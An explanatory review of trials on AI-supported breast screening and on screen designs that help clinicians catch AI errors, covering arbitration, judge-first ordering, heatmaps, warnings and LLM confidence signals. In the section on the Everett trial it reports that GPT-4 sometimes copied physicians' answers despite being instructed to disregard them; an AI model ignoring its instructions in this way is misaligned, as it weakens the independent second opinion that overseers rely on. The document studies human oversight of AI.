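The MASAI trial used AI both to sort mammograms and to mark suspicious areas on them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

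The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. A rise would suggest that the new workflow was missing cancers. The table combines the rates from Gommers and colleagues with counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
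| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. That would have lowered the average from two readings per scan to about 1.12, so roughly seven in eight women had only one person look at their mammogram.

The researchers designed the trial to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer.

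The gain in sensitivity is clearer, but it may partly reflect overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Working backwards from this gives about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while interval cancers differed by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within the two years of follow-up. Some would probably have surfaced later, when they were harder to treat, but the trial cannot yet show how many were of this kind and how many were overdiagnosed.

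MASAI is the strongest evidence available to a hospital choosing a workflow, because it compared complete workflows in real screening and followed the women afterwards. It provides much less evidence about what the radiologists themselves contributed. The AI group differed from the other group in several ways at once: most scans had one reader instead of two, readers could see the AI's marks, and scans with high scores got more attention. No group was screened by AI alone or by a single radiologist without the marks. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show how often radiologists found a cancer that the AI had scored as low-risk, or how often they dismissed one that it had marked.

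The first gap is worrying because, in the eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, readers with AI prompts overlooked more of the cancers that the AI had missed. A radiologist reading alone, with no marks on the image, is in a similar position. If MASAI's single readers became less careful, better detection on the high-score scans could have hidden the effect. The trial showed that radiologists and AI were safe together, but this doesn't show that the radiologists corrected the AI.

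### What arbiters did with the AI's flags

When AI replaces the second reader in breast screening, arbitration becomes the main human check on what the AI flags. Several earlier studies only simulated the arbiters' decisions. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used decisions from real arbiters.

They selected 50,000 women screened at two London centres, mostly in 2016, and left out about 4,400, nearly all because Google's system could not process their images. For the other 45,602, they compared two workflows. One used the recall decisions of the two people who had originally read each mammogram. The other kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of Google's system. Kelly and colleagues had measured the system's accuracy on its own.

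Twenty-two NHS readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases, following their centre's usual rules. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one before seeing the first reader's notes and the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. Their decisions did not affect the women's care. Warren and colleagues had 39 months of follow-up, so they could tell when a flag had pointed to a cancer that doctors found only later, between screens or at the next screen.

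The table shows the share of each group that each workflow would have recalled. Before arbitration, a flag from either reader counts as a recall.

| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | One person and AI, before arbitration | One person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
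| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

After arbitration, the two workflows performed almost equally well. Overall sensitivity, counted over 39 months as in Kelly's study, was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without. The arbiters also caught most of the AI's false alarms, overruling it for 2,307 (73.8%) of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall.

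But arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. The percentages imply that the person and the AI together had flagged 124 of the 371 later cancers, and 31 remained flagged after arbitration. With two human readers, the number fell from 51 to 21. Arbiters therefore kept a quarter of the flagged cancers in the AI workflow and about two-fifths in the human one.

It would be unfair to count all of these decisions as human errors. There were 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly wanted to recall and the arbiters did not. For 84 of them, Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's boxes with the true position of the cancer:

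- In 36, the AI had not located the cancer correctly.
- In 24, it had located the cancer and marked nothing else.
- In 20, it had located the cancer but had also marked other areas.
- In 4, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had located only one of them.

In the first group, the arbiters may have been right to reject the area inside the box, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. A score based only on whether the woman had cancer would count these cases as AI successes and arbiter failures. The arbiters' decisions on the 44 women whose cancer the AI had located are harder to explain. Some of those cancers may have been too faint to justify a recall, since the original screening had not found 80 of the full 93 either.

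Earlier mammograms probably contributed. About 75% of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women in the AI workflow who went to arbitration. The AI did not use earlier images, so arbiters who saw no change since the last screen had a reason to discount its flag. False marks may also have contributed, as the AI placed an average of 1.27 wrong boxes on these women's images, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer.

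The arbiters were also looking for a few cancers among many false alarms, since 93% of the women whose cases they saw, across both workflows, did not have cancer. For each correct AI recall they cancelled, they cancelled about 25 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a programme weighs sparing 25 women needless tests and anxiety against delaying one woman's diagnosis by up to three years.

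The first row of the table also shows that arbiters can miss cancers. The original screening service had found all 352 of those cancers, but the study's arbiters, looking at the same images, would have sent home about 26 of the women, or one in fourteen, and about the same number in the AI workflow. Arbitration varies with the people who do it, so a hospital has to measure it like any other part of the workflow.

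### How much work it saves

The AI workflow needed half as many readings for the women whose images the system could process. Those it could not process would still need two human readers, so the overall reduction in readings was 46%. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283, and the increase depended heavily on local rules.

| | Centre that arbitrates disagreements only | Centre that arbitrates every proposed recall |
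|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations with two people reading | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with one person and AI | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% |

Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, and estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. Applying the same multiple to their published counts gives a reduction of about a third at both centres. Either way, the saving is substantial but smaller than the 46% figure. If a centre reserves arbitration for its most senior readers, it will also use more of their time, which is the hardest to replace.

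When two readers check each mammogram, it matters which one the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated replacing either one in a programme where the second readers were more experienced and more accurate. In that study, replacing the second reader was expected to result in fewer detected cancers than replacing the first. A centre that pairs junior and senior staff should check which of them would be the only human reader.

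### Whether readers treat AI differently from a colleague

Warren's arbiters always knew when a flag came from the AI, and in a survey afterwards 15 of 21 said they only "somewhat trusted" it. Radiologists showed a similar reluctance in ScreenTrustCAD, a live trial in Stockholm in which AI acted as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a group of radiologists for discussion. Iversen (2025) reports in *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases* that the group was significantly less likely to recall women whom only the AI had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. The higher rate may not show that the radiologists were too reluctant, because cancer would be more common among the women they recalled if they chose only those with the most convincing AI flags.

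An experiment in Strasbourg separated the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of knowing that an AI had drawn them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The second readers were randomly assigned to see boxes drawn by either a radiologist or an AI, and randomly assigned to be told or not told who had drawn them. The study produced 1,760 decisions, counting each breast separately.

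The final decision was correct 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. The second readers partly made up for this. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a radiologist. Telling second readers that the AI had read first raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

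The software's mistakes may have been easier to see, so this doesn't prove that radiologists are more sceptical of it. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. The effect of disclosure is firmer evidence because it was measured using random allocation.

The second readers were also better at removing false marks than at adding missing ones. Across human and AI first readings, they cleared 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. In 13 cases they rejected a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, but they never rejected one that a radiologist had marked. In six of the 13, they did not know that the marks came from the AI, so distrust of AI cannot explain those rejections. The cancers or the boxes themselves must have made the marks less convincing.

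These numbers would not apply to a real service. Over a third of the women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms. Even after adjustment for normal cancer rates, the results implied recalling 208 women in 1,000 when the AI read first, compared with 39 in Warren's study. One author also works for the AI's maker. The results are more useful for showing which way readers lean.

The Strasbourg results seem to contradict the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists often went along with wrong AI ratings. Those radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas the Strasbourg readers had received a page on the AI's common mistakes and then saw a great many false alarms. Readers may learn from experience whether to trust the AI. If so, arbiters who use a tool that often raises false alarms will learn to dismiss its flags, including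 the correct ones.

### AI as an extra reader in Aberdeen

A Scottish breast screening service hid the AI's results from its first two readers until they had finished, so that the results could not influence them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on this project, GEMINI, which ran at NHS Grampian in 2023 and included 10,889 women. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's marks in front of them.

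The AI sent back 1,345 women in this way. The senior readers recalled 55, and 11 of those had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check raised detection by 10.4%. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, where people had considered recalling them and decided against it. As in Warren's study, the result depended on how much attention the reviewers gave the AI's flags, but here that attention led them to find cancers.

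The senior readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 848 of the 1,345 cases, and they still found three of the cancers in those reviews. Their most common reason for dismissing a flag, given in 54% of dismissals, was that the area had not changed since the last mammogram. Quick dismissal may reflect expertise, and 20% of the women recalled had cancer, close to the service's usual rate. But GEMINI's three-year follow-up is not finished, so nobody knows yet how many of the 1,290 women whose flags the readers dismissed also had cancer.

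Adding an extra reader without other changes raised the number of human readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. De Vries and colleagues therefore simulated ways of saving time elsewhere, assessing 17 workflows in all. In the workflow they preferred, the AI would also replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need recall. Disagreements would still go to a second person. This combination would keep the 10.4% gain and leave the recall rate almost unchanged.

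The simulation's headline saving of 31% assumes one person reviews each of the AI's extra flags. The real service used two or three, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19% respectively. The simulation also assumes first readers would behave the same way if they knew no colleague would read after them, which a live trial would have to test.

In GEMINI, an IT fault also kept the images of nearly 5,000 women from reaching the AI, and the system's own rules excluded another 1,260. The gains apply only to women whose images the AI could read, so they would be smaller across the whole service.

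### The case for less human reading

The argument for going further starts with staffing. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) reports that the UK has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, and that about a quarter of its breast radiologists are likely to retire within five years. If a service cannot find two readers for every mammogram, women may wait longer for results, and strictly requiring human readers could do more harm than using a good machine.

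Hill and Roadevin built a computer model that follows simulated women from their first invitation at age 50 until death. They measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The table compares each way of reading with the current NHS practice of using two readers.

| | Change in lifetime cost per woman | Change in QALYs per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
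|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | – | – | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | £31 less | 0.00019 more | 1,506 |
| Two people and AI | £73 more | 0.00023 more | 1,491 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 0.00009 more | 1,535 |

At the usual NHS value of £20,000 per QALY, AI alone was the most cost-effective option in every run of the model. A human reading costs about £25, compared with about £6 for the AI, including its licence, computer systems and governance. Doubling the AI's cost did not change the ranking.

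Other researchers propose letting AI clear only the safest scans. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations, in which using AI to decide which scans people read could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Going from two readers per scan to one saves only 50%, so a 70% cut would have left at least 40% of the scans with no human reader. In a service that finds 300 cancers a year, a 2.7% loss would mean about eight missed cancers.

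A Dutch team took a related approach and sent radiologists the scans the AI was uncertain about. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that this reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates. However, radiologists also made more mistakes on these scans, so they would spend their time on the cases where they are least reliable. This tendency for the same scans to be difficult for both the AI and radiologists also complicates measures of deference.

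### The case against it

Almost all of the estimated economic benefit of using AI alone is financial. The health gain is 0.00009 QALYs, or about 47 minutes of healthy life per woman, worth £1.80 at the NHS's rate, compared with a saving of £160. The estimated health gain is also very uncertain, with an interval from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094, so the model does not establish that AI alone would be as good for women's health as two people.

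In the model, using AI alone instead of one person with AI saves a further £128 per woman, or about £12.8 million for every 100,000 women, and leads to 29 more deaths from breast cancer. A health service might decide that it could save more lives by spending the money elsewhere, which is the reasoning behind the £20,000 figure, but it should make that decision openly. Calling AI alone the most cost-effective option leaves out the fact that one person with AI also costs less than current practice and leads to fewer deaths than AI alone.

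The data behind "AI alone" also involved people. Hill and Roadevin took their accuracy figures from ScreenTrustCAD, where radiologists discussed every examination flagged by a person or the AI before recalling any woman, as Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* explains. If the AI recalled women by itself, the service would lose the check that removed nearly three-quarters of false AI recalls in Warren's study.

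The model also does not allow for changes in the AI's performance over time. Kelly and colleagues noticed the threshold problem in London by comparing the system with the first human reader, which would not have been possible in a service with no human readings. Such a service would still need some human readers, because Google's system could not process 8.7% of women in Warren's study and the system in Aberdeen excluded 10.4%. Other products may exclude fewer.

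*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to reduce workload, but not to replace the radiologist. That conclusion is fair for now, because a large randomised trial with follow-up supports removing one of the two human readers, while the evidence for removing both comes from simulations and past records.

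Most hospital departments have less room to experiment than a screening programme. In many, only one person reads each scan, so replacing that reader with AI would leave no human reading it, and the MASAI result cannot justify that. Emergency patients are also more likely to be ill than women attending routine screening, so more of the scans that AI clears could show disease. These departments can use AI to mark findings, to order the worklist or, as Aberdeen did, to check finished reports.

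### What the EDITH trial will test

EDITH, a UK trial of AI-assisted breast screening, should settle some of these questions. It started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to about 30 sites, with £10 million of public funding, according to Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. The NHS will change its screening only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as current practice. *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (University of Glasgow, 2026) reports that, as of March, the UK's screening advisory committee did not recommend AI for this purpose.

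The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out the design. About 660,000 women will take part unless they opt out. Chance will assign each clinic day to one of three workflows:

1. Two people read each mammogram, as now.
2. One person reads it and the AI acts as the second reader.
3. The AI reads it first. One person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two people read those with a high likelihood, all of them knowing the AI's result. Scans with a very high likelihood always go to arbitration.

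The rule for very high scores stops ordinary readers from dismissing the AI's strongest warnings on their own. Arbiters can still dismiss them, as they often did in Warren's study. At least one person will look at every image, and at least two will take part in final decisions about cancer. The trial therefore has no group in which AI reads alone, so it cannot test the option that ranked best in the economic model.

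To count as an improvement, an AI workflow must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than two human readers do, and recall no more than two extra women per 1,000. Women whose images the AI cannot read will have two human readers but will stay in their assigned group for the analysis, so the results will reflect the whole service. Each centre will also be randomly assigned one of the approved AI products.

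EDITH should reveal more than MASAI about the readers. The researchers plan to study how readers' behaviour and performance vary with their experience, how long they have been working, the number of scans in a batch, the AI product and its threshold. They will also count arbitrations. They could then look for signs that readers become less careful with low-score scans, or that arbiters dismiss more flags as false alarms increase.

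Each centre in the EDITH trial will begin with a short period in which two people read as usual and may also consider the AI's result. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that this lets staff check the system and get used to its output before they depend on it. A hospital outside the trial could do the same after its shadow-mode test.

The main results are not due until around 2029, and results on interval cancers will take longer because each woman needs about three years of follow-up. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

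## Presenting the output so that it can be checked

Once a hospital has decided who reviews the AI's output, it has to decide what that person sees on the screen and when. This matters because people tend to skip a check that takes as much effort as doing the job themselves.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 people to test this idea. Participants looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they followed the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, the explanation helped them catch the AI's errors, because checking it was much less work than solving the maze. Simpler explanations helped more, and so did higher payments for correct answers. However, clinicians judging a shadow on a lung can rarely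 be as certain as someone who traces a path through a maze to see whether it leads out.

Sánchez's comparison of detection and diagnosis suggests that a marked lesion is easier to check than a written diagnosis. But checking the marks only exposes false alarms, and a clinician must still read the whole image to find a lesion that the software missed.

A risk score of 72% alone doesn't show a clinician what to check. If the screen also lists what raised the score, such as a fast pulse and a high white cell count, the clinician can at least confirm that those measurements are right and belong to this patient.

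Some of the facts behind a written diagnosis are easy to verify. In one trial, a physician noticed that the AI had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C). According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

### Who judges first

Hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own can protect the clinician's judgment. Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend this order in an essay for *Time*. One of them had been part of a Duke University team that tested a brain-scan tool. The tool helped experts find subtle damage but often mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous.

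*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of presenting an AI's answers to radiologists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

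Judging first seemed to help when the AI was wrong and hurt slightly when it was right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the judge-first group was correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. With so few readers, these differences could be due to chance.

The judge-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They also found the AI less useful. Recording an answer first may protect readers from bad advice partly by making them ignore the AI's advice, whether good or bad.

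Physicians working on a patient's history have been more willing to change their minds. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered four questions and could revise each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man playing the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. They had much room to improve, since only 12% had answered the first question correctly. The experiment also used only one case.

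*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders on written cases. Seventy US physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the tool, and then decided whether to revise. These first answers also served as the measure of performance without AI.

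| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | – |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance. For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

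This result favors showing the AI's analysis first, but it has limited bearing on oversight. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so anything that moved physicians closer to its answers would probably have raised their scores. The averages don't show which group was better at catching the AI's mistakes. But Everett and colleagues found that in the physician-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis.

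The physician-first group also got a worse second opinion because the AI had seen their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The AI sometimes copied the physicians' answers even though it was instructed to disregard them. A hospital can prevent this by giving the AI only the case and hiding its result until the clinician has answered. The trial did not test that arrangement, so it may underestimate the benefit of having clinicians judge first.

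Judging first is still the better default when a hospital relies on clinicians to catch errors. Clinicians then have their own view to compare with the AI's, and the hospital has the unaided answer it needs to calculate relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. However, clinicians who judge first may reject some good advice.

### Explanations and heatmaps

Developers have often tried to make AI easier to check by adding an explanation. For images, this is usually a heatmap, which colors the areas that most influenced the software's output.

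A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that this may help little. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI's predictions.

| | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
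| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the software's output but not what the software detected there, so the clinician still has to interpret the image.

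A later study suggests that heatmaps can make readers less accurate. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. The radiographers judged each image first without AI, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's yes-or-no answer and its percentage confidence. On examinations with an abnormality, their accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% with the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% with the yes-or-no answer.

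However, the yes-or-no answer did not make the AI's errors easier to catch. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 62.3% unaided to 58.8% with the heatmap and 57.5% after the yes-or-no answer. The confidence percentage could also mislead, as it was 99.3% for one of the AI's wrong answers. Rainey and colleagues deliberately used a poor tool, which was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. All participants saw the heatmap first, and many viewed the X-rays on a phone, so the study is weak evidence of how large these effects would be in a hospital.

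LLMs can give a written explanation with a diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw a plain diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without AI. The gains were 5.0 points with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points with the list, and either could be due to chance.

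Spitzer and colleagues attribute the advantage of the step-by-step format to radiologists using the reasoning to spot the AI's errors, but their data give this explanation little support. When the AI was wrong, about 30% of diagnoses matched its answer in the step-by-step group, about the same as in the plain group. When the AI's diagnosis was right but its reasoning was faulty, radiologists agreed with the diagnosis 94% of the time, so they were probably not relying on the reasoning. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%). The format's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

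The list of five diagnoses looks riskier. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 80% if it was faulty. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth possibility. The comparison uses only seven cases with a wrong first suggestion, and the AI did not get all seven wrong in the other formats.

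An explanation is most useful when it points to something the clinician can quickly verify, such as a blood result or an area that has changed since the last scan. It must also settle whether the output is correct, which the misleading citations in the CORA experiment apparently did not do.

### The cost of making people stop and think

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick decisions to make people think. Other examples are a checklist, a pause before the final diagnosis, and a requirement to name an alternative. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety measures in medicine and aviation.

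In experiments with one-off decisions, these forcing steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But the same paper cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three different forcing steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The steps were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

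Forcing steps can also make people reject good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which such steps reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chooses a screen by asking staff which one they prefer could pick the one that protects patients least. Staff irritation still matters, because a clinician who resents a compulsory text box can type a full stop just to get past it.

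It is unclear whether judging a case before seeing the AI's output takes longer. In the study of dog X-rays, it took no longer on average, although readers' speeds varied widely. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of CT scans for lung nodules, found that reading first, then reviewing the AI's marks, added about 78 seconds per scan, while showing the marks from the start saved about 11 seconds. Neither result was statistically significant, but if the 78-second increase is real, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would need another 52 minutes. A hospital should therefore reserve the longest steps for cases where a mistake would do serious harm, and allow time for them in reviewers' workloads.

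### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning takes less time than a forcing step, and its wording matters. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to diagnose a made-up disease from the colors of cells, with advice from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. Students followed fewer wrong suggestions when they learned the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they learned it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in another of their experiments, students who received a warning and the AI's advice made more errors than students who worked without AI.

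A general warning is the same for every case, so a clinician can't use it to decide which outputs to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tried to solve this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

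Half of the trial's design was a general cue and half was specific to the case. At the top of the panel, physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Beside each recommendation, they saw a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average confidence of three LLMs. The trial's registration names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and gives the rules for each color:

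- Red meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the treatment group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three correct recommendations, the gain on the three wrong ones would be about 15 points. In the earlier Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points across all six cases. The cues may therefore undo much of that loss, but the two trials used different physicians and comparisons.

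This is among the best evidence for any warning design, because the participants were physicians and were randomly assigned to see the cues or not. It does not show whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure produced the effect. An average over all six cases also cannot show whether the physicians rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both.

### When the traffic light is wrong

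The trial's errors may have been unusually easy for the three models to detect, because researchers wrote them into the recommendations and they were not necessarily mistakes an LLM would make. In a hospital, the models would have to detect ChatGPT's mistakes, and one of the three would be checking its own output.

Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two LLMs often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude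 models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared, although it examined only 12 such answers. None of these tests used real patients, but they give good reason not to treat three models as three independent opinions.

Suppose each of the three rating models misses 30% of ChatGPT's errors. All three would miss the same error 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their failures were independent, and 30% of the time if they always missed the same errors. The true figure is probably between these, and a hospital could estimate it by running the models on cases that ChatGPT is known to have got wrong.

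The trial also had far more wrong recommendations than a hospital should expect. The next table shows the results for 1,000 cases of a hypothetical red light that appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones.

| | Half of recommendations wrong, as in the trial | 5% of recommendations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights | 450 | 135 |
| Red lights on wrong recommendations | 400 (89%) | 40 (30%) |
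| Wrong recommendations without a red light | 100 of 550 (18%) | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |

With the more accurate tool, seven in ten red lights are false alarms, even though the light works as before. Physicians may learn to ignore it, much as arbiters in breast screening dismissed many of the AI's correct flags along with the false ones. *Aligning incentives*, a paper on the economics of AI adoption, warns that hospitals often add AI to already crowded record screens, where staff are tired of alerts.

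A wrong green light could do more harm than no light, because it signals to the physician that checking is unnecessary. The trial's strict rule for green should make such errors rare, but it also means that slight uncertainty in one model turns the light orange. If most outputs are orange, the color carries little information. A hospital that wants to try this design should test its clinicians on wrong recommendations shown with a green light, as well as on those shown with a red one. It could also drop green altogether and show a warning only when the models disagree, along with the dissenting model's diagnosis, so that the physician has something specific to check.

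### A screen for a chest X-ray tool

These findings suggest a display for software that marks possible lung nodules, though nobody has tested this exact combination. Some of the numbers come from the large randomised trial reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, in which the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 30.3% of X-rays. Reviewers examined most of those X-rays and found that about a third of the positive findings were correct and about three in ten real abnormalities had gone undetected. These rates come from disputed X-rays, so a hospital would have to replace them with its own.

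1. **The X-ray without AI marks.** The reader first sees the image, the previous X-ray and the referring doctor's question. Readers cannot unsee a mark, and the earlier image shows whether a shadow is new.
2. **A quick answer.** The reader clicks on any suspicious spot or chooses "no nodule". This takes seconds and records an unaided judgment. The AI has already analysed the image and never receives the reader's answer, so it cannot copy it.
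3. **An outline around each suspicious area.** The reader can switch it off and see the same area enlarged on both X-rays. This makes a false mark quick to reject. There is no heatmap, because heatmaps have done little to help readers catch errors.
4. **The tool's local record.** Beside the outline is a sentence such as "Two in three marks like this are false alarms here." It describes errors because that wording made students more cautious, and it uses local results because software can be very confident and wrong.
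5. **A plain message when the AI marks nothing.** It could read "No nodule marked. This tool misses about 3 in 10." A green tick would encourage the reader to stop looking.
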